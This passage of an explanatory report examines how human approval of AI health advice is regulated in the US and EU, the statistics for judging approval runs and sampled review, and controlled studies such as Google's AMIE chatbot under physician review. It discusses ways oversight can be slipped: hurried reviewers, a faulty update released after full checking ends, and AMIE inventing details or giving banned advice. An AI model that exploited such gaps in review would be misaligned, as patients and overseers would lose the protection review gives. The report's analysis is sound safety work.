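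A clinician's approval can change the software's legal status because the software then advises the clinician. One of the FDA's examples is software that drafts a treatment plan, which may include medication, for a patient with cognitive impairment. A professional should review, revise and finalise the plan. The software does not meet the third condition because it offers only one plan. But the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other condition. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras, presented the same example as failing only the third condition.

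Human approval does not by itself keep software from being a device. Nolla's app scores acne from facial photographs, and the FDA treats any image that software analyses for a medical purpose as a medical image. On that reading, the app would be a device even while two physicians approved every prescription. Software that checks a continuous glucose monitor every 30 minutes and alerts a clinician to low blood sugar is also a device. By contrast, the FDA lets software use a lung patient's average daily steps to suggest follow-up options to a clinician. The reviewer must also be a professional licensed, registered or certified by a state or other authority, so a coach with only in-house training would not count.

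For a company that relies on this exclusion, the most important change is from approving messages before they are sent to reviewing them afterward. Once messages go straight to users, the software is advising patients, even if the same clinician reads every message an hour later. Going on to review only a sample of messages does not further affect whether the software is a device.

FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the January revision as a way to cut unnecessary regulation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental shift toward deregulation.

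### Wellness apps need no reviewer

Many diet, sleep and fitness apps can avoid these conditions. Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease is not a device. Software that links lifestyle to a chronic condition may be a device, but the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* classes it among the low-risk products for which the FDA does not enforce the rules.

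Under the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), an app may help people work towards a weight-loss goal but may not claim to treat obesity. It may promote a balanced diet that could help someone live well with type 2 diabetes, but it may not guide their medication. If a reading falls outside the normal range for wellness use, the app may suggest seeing a professional, as long as it does not name a disease or call the reading abnormal.

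Whether an app falls in this category depends on its intended use, functions and risk. An app can qualify without human approval of its advice, and adding approval would not turn treatment advice into wellness advice. The company decides whether anyone checks the advice before users see it. The FDA warns that being in the category does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

### The FDA's position on Utah

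Utah can promise not to enforce its own rules, but it can't waive federal device law. Doctronic's AI deals with patients directly, and Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that this use meets the FDA's definition of a device. Supporters of Utah's pilot see the AI as taking part in medical practice, which states regulate. Senator Kirk Cullimore called this principle "doctor, not device" in the Utah Department of Commerce's announcement.

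The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. An FDA spokesperson said the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots and was committed to encouraging innovation while keeping safety central. That statement neither approves nor objects to the Utah programme. Dinsmore goes further, reporting that the FDA declined to comment because the matter was outside its purview. If so, the FDA's position is hard to reconcile with its own guidance on software that advises patients. Either way, Doctronic has no public ruling that its AI is not a device, and a later administration could take a stricter view.

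### Changing a device after authorisation

A company that obtained authorisation could ask the FDA to agree to later changes in advance. The agency finalised its advice on how to do this in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). In such a plan, the company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and how it will assess their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the company can make the changes it covers without a new application each time (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

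This resembles an advance rule, but it governs changes to the software. For example, the maker of an acne app could plan to retrain it on new photographs and release the new version only if it passed a stated accuracy test. That could catch a harmful update before it reached patients, whereas Utah's automatic triggers respond after something has gone wrong.

Some changes still require a new application, and removing a clinician from the decision would probably be one of them, because the device would then have a different user and a different role in care. A company therefore can't assume that a change control plan would let it start releasing recommendations without clinician approval. No chatbot yet had an approved plan of this kind, because the FDA had not authorised any AI chatbot.

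### Europe: the ability to intervene

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. Companies must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias.

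None of this requires a person to approve each health recommendation. The level of oversight has to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so a company could argue for human approval of every recommendation in one product and sampled review in another. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers wrote no similar rule for treatment advice.

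In health, the EU AI Act's high-risk category mainly covers AI in medical devices that an outside body must assess under European device law. This includes much of the software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The Act separately lists AI for emergency triage as high-risk. A fitness or diet app with no medical purpose usually falls outside both groups.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

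### What counts as a review

The Illinois Act requires therapists to review and approve AI treatment plans, but it sets no minimum review time, does not specify what they must look at, and has no standard for how many errors they must catch. If a therapist approved 60 plans in an hour, an inspector reading the log would struggle to prove that any of those approvals broke the law. In California, a clinician who reads only the AI's message, without opening the patient's record, has arguably "read and reviewed" it.

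The FDA is the most specific about what the reviewer should see. It recommends that software identify the information it used, point out missing or unexpected data, and explain in plain language how it was built and tested. One of its examples is a tool that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The FDA classes this tool as a device partly because the clinician can't tell which information from the patient's record it considered or what most influenced the result. The agency also treats software for urgent decisions as a device, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the advice independently. These conditions concern whether the software makes a proper review possible, but a clinician can still approve its advice without reading the explanation.

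There are good reasons not to set a minimum review time in law. A one-line reminder needs less attention than a treatment plan, and a reviewer could satisfy a two-minute rule by leaving the screen open. Lawmakers can instead make professionals fully responsible for the AI output they use, as Illinois does with therapists, which gives them a reason to read it.

That pressure falls on the individual therapist, although the company often decides how many cases are in the queue. It also works mostly after harm has occurred, and only if somebody traces the harm to the approval. A law could instead require services to measure their reviewers' catch rate, the share of the AI's real errors that reviewers notice and correct, for example by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the queue. None of these laws requires services to measure the catch rate. Utah's agreement rates can't substitute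 for it, because careless approvals also raise them.

### Licensing AI as a practitioner

Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, is among those who want AI to meet standards like those for doctors before it prescribes. This is because, as Penn LDI points out, one generative AI model can interpret laboratory results, dose medicines and counsel patients, which makes it more like a practitioner than a conventional device.

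Doctors pass examinations, train under supervision and then receive a licence, which a board can later restrict or withdraw. A similar path for AI would begin with tests before it dealt with any patients. Humans would then approve its recommendations until it earned independence for a defined set of tasks. Utah's pilots already have the supervised stage, but Bressman told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the state should have demanded data on prescription refills before the launch. He compared the current approach to medicine in the early 20th century, before medical schools and boards agreed on national benchmarks. Such benchmarks would replace the pass marks that each company now negotiates for itself.

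Legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Many of the bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI. Depending on the details of the tests, a licence could require a demanding national examination, as Bressman wants, or serve mainly as a way around laws that allow only humans to prescribe.

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, objects to AI practising medicine on its own at all. In HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), he says it would have to meet the same very high standards as humans, and he doubts it can. Cicero's health policy director, Adam Meier, attributes much of the resistance to economic fears among doctors and other health workers. Those fears may be real, but pointing to them doesn't answer the clinical objection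 from Alan Smith, who heads Utah's medical licensing board. He often finds that a patient's medical history or situation has changed after six months. For example, a blood thinner that was once safe can become dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer.

Licensing also suits people better than software in some respects. A company can replace a licensed model overnight, so a licence for AI would need rules about updates, much like a change control plan, and perhaps a new examination after a major update. Doctors also have a strong reason to be careful because losing a licence means losing their livelihood. An AI has no such reason, so the penalty would have to fall on the company or a supervising clinician. PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back* lists responsibility for a missed contraindication among the questions that remain open.

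It is also unclear who would issue the licence. Medical boards have experience judging doctors but not testing software. Smith says his board had no say in the Doctronic pilot. Nolla met the board before its pilot began, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee reviews of Nolla's prescriptions, but the state's AI office decides when Nolla can move to lighter review.

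## Statistical theory: what a run of approvals can prove

None of these laws sets a number of correct recommendations after which people can stop checking an AI. Utah chose 250 cases for its first stage, and Legion Health's AI must also reach more than 98% agreement on them. Probability theory can show how much such a run proves, but only if later cases resemble the earlier ones and reviewers notice the errors, and neither is safe to assume in a health app.

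### A run without errors

Suppose reviewers check 250 recommendations and find nothing wrong. A perfect AI would produce this result, but an AI with an error rate of 0.5% would also produce it 29% of the time. A clean run can therefore put an upper limit on the error rate, but it can't prove that the rate is zero.

Let p be the true error rate, so that the chance of one recommendation being right is 1 − p. If the cases are independent, meaning that an error in one makes an error in the next neither more nor less likely, the chance that n in a row are right is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

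(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The limit is 1.2% after 250 clean cases and 0.3% after 1,000. To rule out a harm that affects one user in 10,000, a service needs about 30,000 clean cases.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to surgeons' claims that their keyhole operations had no serious complications. They used published series of appendix and gallbladder operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The upper limit on the rate of these complications ranged from 4 to 120 in 1,000 operations across the series. These are the highest rates the data allow, and the true rates may have been far lower.

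A service often knows something about its AI before the run begins. Bayesian statistics combines this knowledge, called a prior, with the new results. If reviewers had already found 20 errors in 1,000 renewals of similar drugs, and the service counted those cases as heavily as the new ones, 250 clean cases would only lower its estimated error rate from 2% to 1.6%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using all the available information, partly because priors meant to be neutral can give conflicting results. After 250 clean cases, two standard neutral priors give average error rates of 0.4% and 0.2%.

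The rule of three is also too pessimistic when a service adds up the limits for several steps. Suppose an AI reads a label, checks for interactions and chooses a refill length, and makes no mistake at any step in 250 cases. Each step has a limit of 1.2%, so the sum is 3.6%, but applying the rule to the whole process gives a limit of only 1.2%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes this compounding pessimism as one of the rule's main shortcomings.

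### What a pass mark lets through

A practical pass mark has to allow some disagreement. Legion's first pass mark allows up to four disagreements in 250 cases. If d is the true disagreement rate, the chance of exactly k disagreements is C(250, k) × d^k × (1 − d)^(250 − k), where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of 250. The chance of passing is the sum of these chances for k from 0 to 4. The table also covers Legion's second pass mark, which allows up to nine disagreements in 1,000 cases.

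| True disagreement rate | Chance of passing with 250 cases | Chance of passing with 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% |
| 2% | 44% | Under 1% |
| 3% | 13% | Almost zero |
| 4% | 3% | Almost zero |

Suppose the service considers a rate of 1% acceptable and 3% unacceptable. It wrongly fails the acceptable AI 11% of the time, which wastes reviewers' labour, and wrongly passes the unacceptable one 13% of the time, which exposes users to more errors. Factories, which use the same reasoning to decide whether to accept a batch of goods, call these chances the producer's risk and the consumer's risk. An operating characteristic curve plots the chance of passing against the true rate, and *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk* recommends it for weighing the two risks against the cost of testing.

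*Attribute Sampling Plans* lists 5% for the producer's risk and 10% for the consumer's as common choices. The 250-case test exceeds both. A stricter pass mark would protect users but fail more good systems, and a looser one would do the reverse. Only a larger test can reduce both risks. A test of 395 cases that allows at most seven disagreements would meet both limits.

Legion's second test makes up for much of the first test's weakness. An AI with a 3% disagreement rate would have less than one chance in 100,000 of passing. But because physicians review these decisions after the fact, about 30 of the 1,000 patients would already have received a decision that a physician disagreed with.

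The rule also has to cover what happens after a failure. If a company can collect another 250 cases and try again, an AI with a 3% rate has about a 50% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. A service could prevent this by counting all attempts by the same version of the AI together.

Another option is to apply the pass mark to the upper limit instead of the observed rate. An AI with four disagreements in 250 cases has an observed rate of 1.6%, but the 95% upper limit is about 3.6%. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) uses such a mark for an AI that helps people evaluate tenders. The test required 95% confidence that the true inconsistency rate was below 5%, and the observed rate was 2.8%.

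If a health app must show with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is below 2%, a test of 250 cases can include at most one disagreement. An AI with a true disagreement rate of 1% would pass that test only 29% of the time. A test of 1,000 cases can include up to 12 disagreements, and the same AI would pass about 79% of the time, which gives the company a reason to collect more evidence. If the pass mark applied only to the observed rate, a poor system could more easily pass by luck when the test is small.

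### When reviewers miss errors

These calculations describe disagreement, which is not the same as error. Let e be the AI's true error rate, s the reviewer's catch rate and f the false objection rate, the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer wrongly rejects. A reviewer disagrees either because the AI is wrong and the reviewer notices, which happens in a share es of cases, or because the AI is right and the reviewer objects anyway, which happens in a share (1 − e)f. The observed disagreement rate D is therefore:

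D = es + (1 − e)f

Suppose the AI is wrong in 3% of cases, and reviewers catch a third of the errors and never reject a correct recommendation. Reviewers then disagree with 1% of recommendations, while another 2% are wrong but get approved and reach users. If the service sees 99% agreement and removes the approval gate, the share of recommendations that reach users with errors rises from 2% to 3%. Someone who mistook the 1% disagreement rate for the error rate would think reviewers had caught every error, and would expect only 1% to reach users without the gate.

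An AI with this error rate would pass the 250-case test 89% of the time with these reviewers, but only 13% of the time with reviewers who caught every error. A company can therefore improve its chances of advancing by hurrying its reviewers, without improving the AI. False objections lower the chance of passing. If reviewers wrongly rejected 2% of correct recommendations, a perfect AI would pass only 44% of the time.

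Missed errors also weaken the rule of three. After n approvals with no objection, the upper limit of about 3/n applies to es, the share of recommendations that are wrong and get caught, so the limit on the error rate e is about 3/(ns). If reviewers catch a third of errors, 250 straight approvals show only that the error rate is below about 3.6%, and it takes 90,000 straight approvals to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000.

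The equation can be solved for the true error rate:

e = (D − f)/(s − f)

If s equals f, the reviewer objects to right and wrong recommendations equally often, and the agreement rate contains no information about the AI. Otherwise, a service can estimate the AI's error rate, e, if it knows s and f. It can measure the catch rate, s, with seeded errors, but it needs a fair number of them. If reviewers catch 10 of 30, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from 17% to 53%. With observed disagreement at 1% and no false objections, the AI's error rate could be anywhere from 1.9% to 5.8%. The estimated error rate will be too low if the seeded errors are easier to spot than real ones.

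*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends comparing how often reviewers override a machine with the machine's measured error rate. If the machine makes errors and a reviewer never overrides it, the reviewer is not really reviewing. With an AI that has a 3% error rate, a perfect reviewer would approve 250 cases in a row only about once in 2,000 attempts, so a service that sees such a run should test the reviewer before it relaxes the approval requirement.

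### Weighing errors by harm

An agreement rate counts trivial and dangerous errors alike, so a service could score errors by harm instead. If a late reminder about a blood test scores 1 and a missed drug interaction scores 100, an AI with five late reminders totals 5, while one with four late reminders and one missed interaction totals 104. But the scores are a matter of judgment, and a single total would let an AI offset a dangerous error by avoiding many trivial ones. Setting a separate limit for each level of harm is safer, as Nolla's rules do by allowing no missed hard stops.

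Limits on the rate of the worst errors are difficult to test because such errors are rare. If an AI makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 cases, there is a 78% chance that none will occur in a run of 250. Testing the dangerous situation directly requires fewer cases. Suppose 1% of an app's users are pregnant, and the service gives the AI 300 realistic test cases in which pregnancy should block a prescription. If the AI blocks all 300, the upper limit on its failure rate with pregnant users is 1%, or 1 in 10,000 across all users. Establishing the same limit with ordinary cases would take about 30,000 of them. How far the smaller test can be relied on depends on how closely its cases resemble what pregnant users type, including those who don't mention that they are pregnant.

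A service can also sample risky cases more heavily, as long as it corrects for this afterwards. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), which audits the errors of clinical AI, labels each error by harm and divides the recorded events into groups. It samples at least two events from each group, if the group has that many, and allocates the rest of the sample in proportion to group size. It then weights each sampled event by the number of events it represents.

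Suppose an app issues 200 recommendations about medicines and 9,800 about other matters, and reviewers check 100 of each. They find five errors about medicines and one elsewhere. Each sampled medicine case represents two cases and each of the others represents 98, so the estimate is 10 + 98 = 108 errors in 10,000, or about 1.1%. Without this weighting, the estimate would be six errors in 200, or 3%. The weighted estimate is very uncertain because most of it comes from the single error outside medicines, but the service has learned far more about its medicine advice than it would have from an even 2% sample.

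Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as an error or how harmful it is, so *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* had ten clinicians rate the same 50 errors. The clinicians judged whether each decision needed correcting before they saw any correction drafted by a model.

### Dodge's plan for reducing checks

A single test decides whether to remove the gate, but it can't decide when to bring it back. Harold Dodge published a plan in 1943 that does both, for factories that make a continuous stream of goods. As Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes it, the inspector checks every item until i items in a row are good. The inspector then checks only a fraction f, chosen without bias, and returns to full checking as soon as one of them is defective. (Here f is the fraction checked, not the false objection rate.)

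The share of items checked in the long run depends on how long each phase lasts. Let p be the defect rate. To get i good items in a row, the inspector must first get i − 1 and then one more, and has to start again if that one is defective. Working this through gives an average of (1 − (1 − p)^i)/(p(1 − p)^i) items in full checking. During sampling, each item has a chance fp of being both defective and checked, so this phase lasts 1/(fp) items on average, of which the inspector checks 1/p. Dividing the items checked in both phases by all the items gives:

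Share inspected = f/(f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i)

If i = 250, f = 10% and p = 1%, people check about 58% of cases. Full checking lasts 1,134 cases on average, because an AI with a 1% error rate seldom gets 250 in a row right. Sampling then lasts 1,000 cases on average, of which people check about 100. By contrast, Legion's AI can leave its gate after exactly 250 requests, even with up to four disagreements.

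If inspectors correct every defect they check, the share of items that go out defective is p multiplied by the share not inspected. With the same i and f, the results are:

| AI's error rate | Share checked | Errors reaching users, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 12% | 0.09% |
| 0.5% | 28% | 0.36% |
| 1% | 58% | 0.42% |
| 2% | 95% | 0.11% |
| 3% | 99.6% | 0.01% |

A worse AI can therefore send fewer errors to users, because people check almost everything. The outgoing error rate peaks at about 0.44%, when the AI is wrong in roughly 0.8% of cases. ASTM's *E2819-11*, an industrial standard for this kind of sampling, calls this peak the average outgoing quality limit. The limit is useful to a health service because the service can promise a limit on the errors users receive without knowing the AI's error rate in advance.

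The plan can be disruptive because one defect brings back full checking, and an app would need enough reviewers on call to handle it. In 1951, Dodge and Torrey proposed a gentler version, in which the inspector returns to full checking only if a second defect turns up soon after the first. Because this gives weaker protection against a sudden decline in quality, they also proposed having the inspector check the next four items as soon as a defect appears. In 1955, Lieberman and Solomon added several levels of sampling, so that an inspector could reduce checks in steps after a good record. A health app could similarly check 20% of recommendations, then 10%, then 5%, and move back one level when errors appear.

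### Where health advice breaks the assumptions

Dodge's formula assumes that the defect rate is constant and that items are independent. *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* (Derman, Johns and Lieberman) calls this statistical control. An AI's errors are often not independent. If the model is wrong about one drug, it may make the same mistake with every patient who takes it. It could get 250 cases in a row right because none of those patients took the drug, then start making errors when a clinic that often prescribes it joins the service.

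In *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, Lieberman (1953) proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without statistical control. Hryniewicz gives the formula for this limit as (1 − f)/(1 + if), which is 3.5% for i = 250 and f = 10%, about eight times the earlier limit. This is the worst case, which White described in 1965 as an "evil demon" outwitting the inspector. The demon makes 250 good items while the inspector checks everything, then makes only defective ones once checking drops to one in ten. On average, the inspector finds a defective item on the tenth try, after nine have gone out. A faulty update to a health app, released just after full checking ends, could have a similar effect.

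Dodge also considered sudden declines in quality. If the error rate jumps to r and a fraction f of items is sampled, the chance that sampling misses every error in the next N items is (1 − fr)^N. With a 10% sample and a jump to 5%, this chance falls to 5% after about 600 recommendations, about 30 of which will be wrong.

The formula also assumes that inspectors find every defect in the items they check. Decrouez and Robinson make this assumption in *Bias-Corrected Estimation in Continuous Sampling Plans*, their study of Australian border inspections, where officials use Dodge's plan for low-risk goods, but they concede that it is unlikely to hold in practice. In a health app, an error that the reviewer misses reaches the user and also counts towards the run of good cases. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time and reviewers catch only a third of the errors in the cases they check, the plan inspects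 20% of cases, compared with 58% if reviewers caught every error. Errors then reach users in 0.93% of cases instead of 0.42%, so the plan removes only about 7% of the AI's errors.

The limit on outgoing errors also depends on correcting them before release, so it holds only if full checking is an approval gate. A service that reviews cases after release can still use the same plan to decide how many to check, but the plan no longer protects the people whose cases revealed the problem.

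The formulas describe a very long run, which is a further difficulty for small services. In Mayureesawan's simulations, they were very good approximations for Dodge's plan from about 2,000 items. A service that estimates its AI's error rate from the plan's records also needs a correction, because the results determine when each phase stops. Decrouez and Robinson show that this can bias the ordinary estimate, errors found divided by cases checked, and they provide corrected versions.

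### Release by case

Dodge's plan picks cases to check without regard to their content. A service could instead skip human approval when the AI is confident and the possible harm is small, and keep it for all other cases.

Suppose an AI makes 300 errors in 10,000 recommendations, with 50 in the half it is most confident about and 250 in the other half. If reviewers check every recommendation and catch a third of the errors, 200 reach users. If the service releases the confident half without review, all 50 of its errors reach users, along with 167 from the other half. That halves the reviewers' work but lets through 217 errors, 17 more than before. If reviewers used the extra time to catch half the errors in the remaining cases, only 175 would reach users, fewer than when they checked everything.

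This works only if the AI's confidence separates good answers from bad ones. Ideally the confidence is also calibrated, meaning the AI is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Language models often fail to meet these conditions. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, tested several models on 500 medical questions and made the information more uncertain or incomplete. The models became less accurate, but their confidence did not fall to match, so unsafe, confident errors increased. Consumer apps are especially prone to this problem because users often leave out important facts.

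In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which a small language model takes a patient's history, orders tests and proposes a diagnosis. The same model is then given only the medical evidence and rates whether it is sufficient on a five-level scale. The model's diagnosis and reasoning are hidden at this step because the researchers wanted to avoid relying on its assessment of its own answer. The system converts the probabilities of the five ratings into a score between 0 and 1.

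A hospital first runs the system on its own past cases and sets the cutoff so that the top half would go out without review. It may use the cutoff only if the lower 95% confidence limit on accuracy in that half is at least 95%. If the system fails this test, the hospital can run each consultation five times and release the cases in which the runs agree. If that also fails, clinicians review everything.

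On 551 records of common acute illnesses, the model was right in 84% of cases overall and in 98.9% of the top half by confidence. Three of its 88 wrong diagnoses fell in that half and would have gone out without review. When the researchers instead prompted the model for a confidence score, it gave 1.0 or 0.95 in more than 60% of cases, so there was no clear cutoff for the top half.

The method worked better on some sets of cases than on others. For acute abdominal pain, where different illnesses look alike, accuracy in the top half was 96.7%, too close to the target, and the hospital would have needed the five runs. On a set of cases from many specialties, the model was right only 48% of the time, and the protocol sent every case to clinicians. It did the same for liver cancer records that lacked imaging results, because repeated runs can't restore missing evidence and may produce the same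 wrong diagnosis each time. These tests used stored records and hospital diagnoses, so they don't show how well the method would handle messages from app users. Still, the uneven results are a good reason for a service to test its cutoff on its own cases and be prepared to release none of them.

Release by case may also save less labour than a company hopes. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) reports precision of 97 to 99% for an AI's most confident prescriptions, but these made up only 14 to 18% of cases. Across all cases, precision was 70 to 75%.

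A good average can hide poor calibration for a rare condition. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites research in which such poor calibration made holding back uncertain cases harmful for under-represented conditions. It also cites a study in which clinicians who learned that a model had declined to answer missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians who had no model. Reviewers of the held-back cases may therefore need to see them without a label saying that the AI was unsure.

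Once the AI's confident recommendations skip review, the rate at which reviewers agree with it covers only the difficult cases. The service still needs people to check a random sample of the cases that skipped review to find out whether its confidence cutoff remains safe.

### New versions, users and tasks

All this evidence concerns one AI doing one task for one group of people. The error rate can change even if the software stays the same. Suppose an app is wrong for 0.5% of users under 65 and 10.5% of older users. If older people make up 5% of its users, the overall error rate is 1%. If an advertising campaign raises their share to 30%, the rate becomes 3.5%. The original 250 test cases would have included only 12 or 13 older users, too few to reveal the problem reliably.

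Past approvals are even weaker evidence when the AI takes on a new task. An AI that has correctly renewed 1,000 blood pressure prescriptions has shown that it can check whether a treatment still suits a patient, but not that it can choose a treatment. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed governance framework for clinical AI, therefore grants autonomy separately for each combination of task type, care pathway version and hospital unit. An app could do the same for each combination of task, model version and user group, but it would have to collect enough cases for each one, so recommendations for small groups might need human approval for years.

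A new model version may be better on average and still make mistakes that the old one did not. The service can run it on logged cases before release. If it gives the same recommendation in 980 out of 1,000, clinicians need to examine only the 20 that changed. This takes little review time, but it won't catch an error that both versions make if reviewers missed it the first time. It also can't fully test a version that asks different questions, because the log doesn't contain the answers users would have given.

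Restoring the approval gate for a short period fills some of these gaps. At two minutes each, reviewing 1,000 recommendations takes about 33 hours of labour, and an app that issues 10,000 a day would collect them in a few hours. But if those hours all fell on a Monday morning, the sample would include few of the users who write at night. A service could also give the old record less weight, for example by counting ten old cases as one new case in a Bayesian prior, but it would have to guess the right weight.

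### Charts that detect a decline

Some declines have no obvious cause or date, so a service in sampled review has to look for them. Walter Shewhart developed the control chart to do this in factories. Suppose reviewers check 500 cases a month and normally disagree with 1%, or five cases. The standard deviation is the square root of 500 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 2.2. A common rule is to investigate when the count is at least three standard deviations above the average, which here means 12 or more disagreements in a month. Chance alone would produce a count that high about once in 16 years.

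The chart is slow to detect a moderate decline. If the disagreement rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the chance of an alarm in any one month is 30%, and the first alarm takes more than three months on average. A service that releases 10,000 recommendations a day would release about 900,000 in three months. If each disagreement reflects a real error, about 9,000 more of those recommendations would be wrong than at the 1% rate.

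A cumulative sum chart detects gradual declines sooner because its total carries over from earlier months. Each month, the service adds the number of disagreements above a reference value, such as seven, or subtracts any shortfall, but never lets the total go below zero. Three months with 9, 10 and 11 disagreements would not trigger the first chart. On the cumulative chart they add 2, 3 and 4, for a total of 9, which would exceed an alarm level of 8. A lower alarm level detects problems sooner but causes more false alarms.

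An alarm is useful only if it leads to action. *ClinGuard* proposes a "circuit breaker" that reduces the AI's autonomy when a measure crosses its threshold, and it monitors both overall performance and gaps between patient groups.

Either chart can also miss a decline in the AI's accuracy if the reviewers get worse at the same time. If the AI's error rate doubles from 2% to 4% while the reviewers' catch rate falls from one half to one quarter, disagreement stays at 1%. Separately charting the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch in the monthly sample would reveal the fall in the catch rate.

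## Controlled studies of AI care under human approval

Agreement rates and control charts depend on reviewers' decisions, so they can't show whether those decisions are right. A controlled study adds an outside measure, such as patients' blood glucose, their symptoms, or the judgment of physicians who took no part in the review. Researchers have run such studies on AI that takes medical histories, offers therapy, or sets insulin doses, often with a person supervising.

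The results can support three different claims, and each claim needs its own comparison.

| Claim | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| The AI and its reviewer do well together | Reviewed AI advice against ordinary care |
| The AI does well alone | Unreviewed AI advice against ordinary care or a known right answer |
| The reviewer adds something | The same AI's advice with and without review |

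The distinction matters to a service that wants to relax its approval requirement. An AI and its reviewer together may match ordinary doctors because the AI needs no correction, or because the reviewer constantly corrects its mistakes. Removing the requirement would do little harm in the first case but a great deal in the second.

### Google's approval gate for a medical chatbot

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested physician approval in a version of Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and history but must not give them a diagnosis or recommend treatment. A second program checks each reply before the patient sees it and tries up to three times to remove any advice specific to the patient. Once AMIE has enough information, it ends the conversation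 and drafts a clinical note and a message telling the patient the likely diagnosis and next steps. The patient receives this message only if a physician approves it.

The researchers interviewed ten physicians to design the review screen. It shows the full conversation on the left, the note in the middle, and the draft message on the right. The note has sections for what the patient reported, any measurements or findings, the possible diagnoses, and the plan. The reviewer can edit the note and the message, then send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. In later interviews, reviewers said they wanted more ways to contact the patient or escalate the case.

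Actors played patients in 60 invented cases with known diagnoses. They went through each case three times by text, once with AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Each of the two human groups had 20 clinicians. Like AMIE, the clinicians had to withhold individual advice, and they wrote the same kinds of notes and messages. Twenty physicians with more experience reviewed the drafts without knowing who had written them, and 19 other physicians graded the results.

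AMIE kept to the ban on individual advice in 90% of consultations, compared with 92% for the nurses and assistants and 72% for the physicians. Reviewers sent AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 cases. The graders rated overall quality favourably in 68% of AMIE's reviewed cases, 43% of the nurses' and assistants', and 35% of the physicians'.

AMIE and its reviewers therefore did well together, but the comparison put the human clinicians at a disadvantage. They had not been trained to work this way, and physicians normally discuss a diagnosis as they take a history. Vedadi and colleagues, who all worked for Alphabet, Google's parent company, warn against using the results to judge how these professions perform in real clinics.

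Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing an AMIE case than physicians in an earlier Google study spent on a full text consultation. At that rate, a physician could handle about 1.7 times as many patients, far short of the tenfold increase Lotus wants. AMIE's notes were longer than the clinicians' and took slightly more time to review. Reviewers said reading and editing took significant effort.

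### What the reviewers' edits did

The Google study also comes close to testing what a reviewer adds, because the graders assessed the notes before and after the edits. Edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases and worsened them in 13. Edits to human drafts helped more often, improving the diagnoses in 12 of the physicians' cases and 10 of the nurses' and assistants'. Edits to AMIE's plans tended to improve the follow-up advice but worsen the choice of tests. Overall, the graders found no statistically significant improvement in diagnoses or plans.

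Across all three groups, the reviewers saw a clinically significant reason to edit about 40% of the sections they read. But the graders judged that reviewers had not edited the patient message appropriately in 43% of AMIE's cases.

Reviewers may still have been more useful than the grades suggest. They often shortened AMIE's notes by deleting its reasons for a diagnosis, which could lower a grade without affecting the patient's care. They also consistently corrected details that AMIE had invented or misremembered. Such mistakes can be serious. In one case, AMIE missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated gallbladder inflammation as less likely.

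The comparison of edits also leaves out the benefit of blocking a message. In four AMIE cases, the reviewer chose a follow-up consultation instead of sending the draft, but the patients were invented, so the study could not show whether this helped. And 60 cases are too few to measure protection against rare, dangerous errors, which is one of the main reasons to require human approval. The study gives a service good reason to doubt that routine editing improves a strong AI's work, but much less reason to stop physicians from blocking its advice.

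### AMIE with real patients

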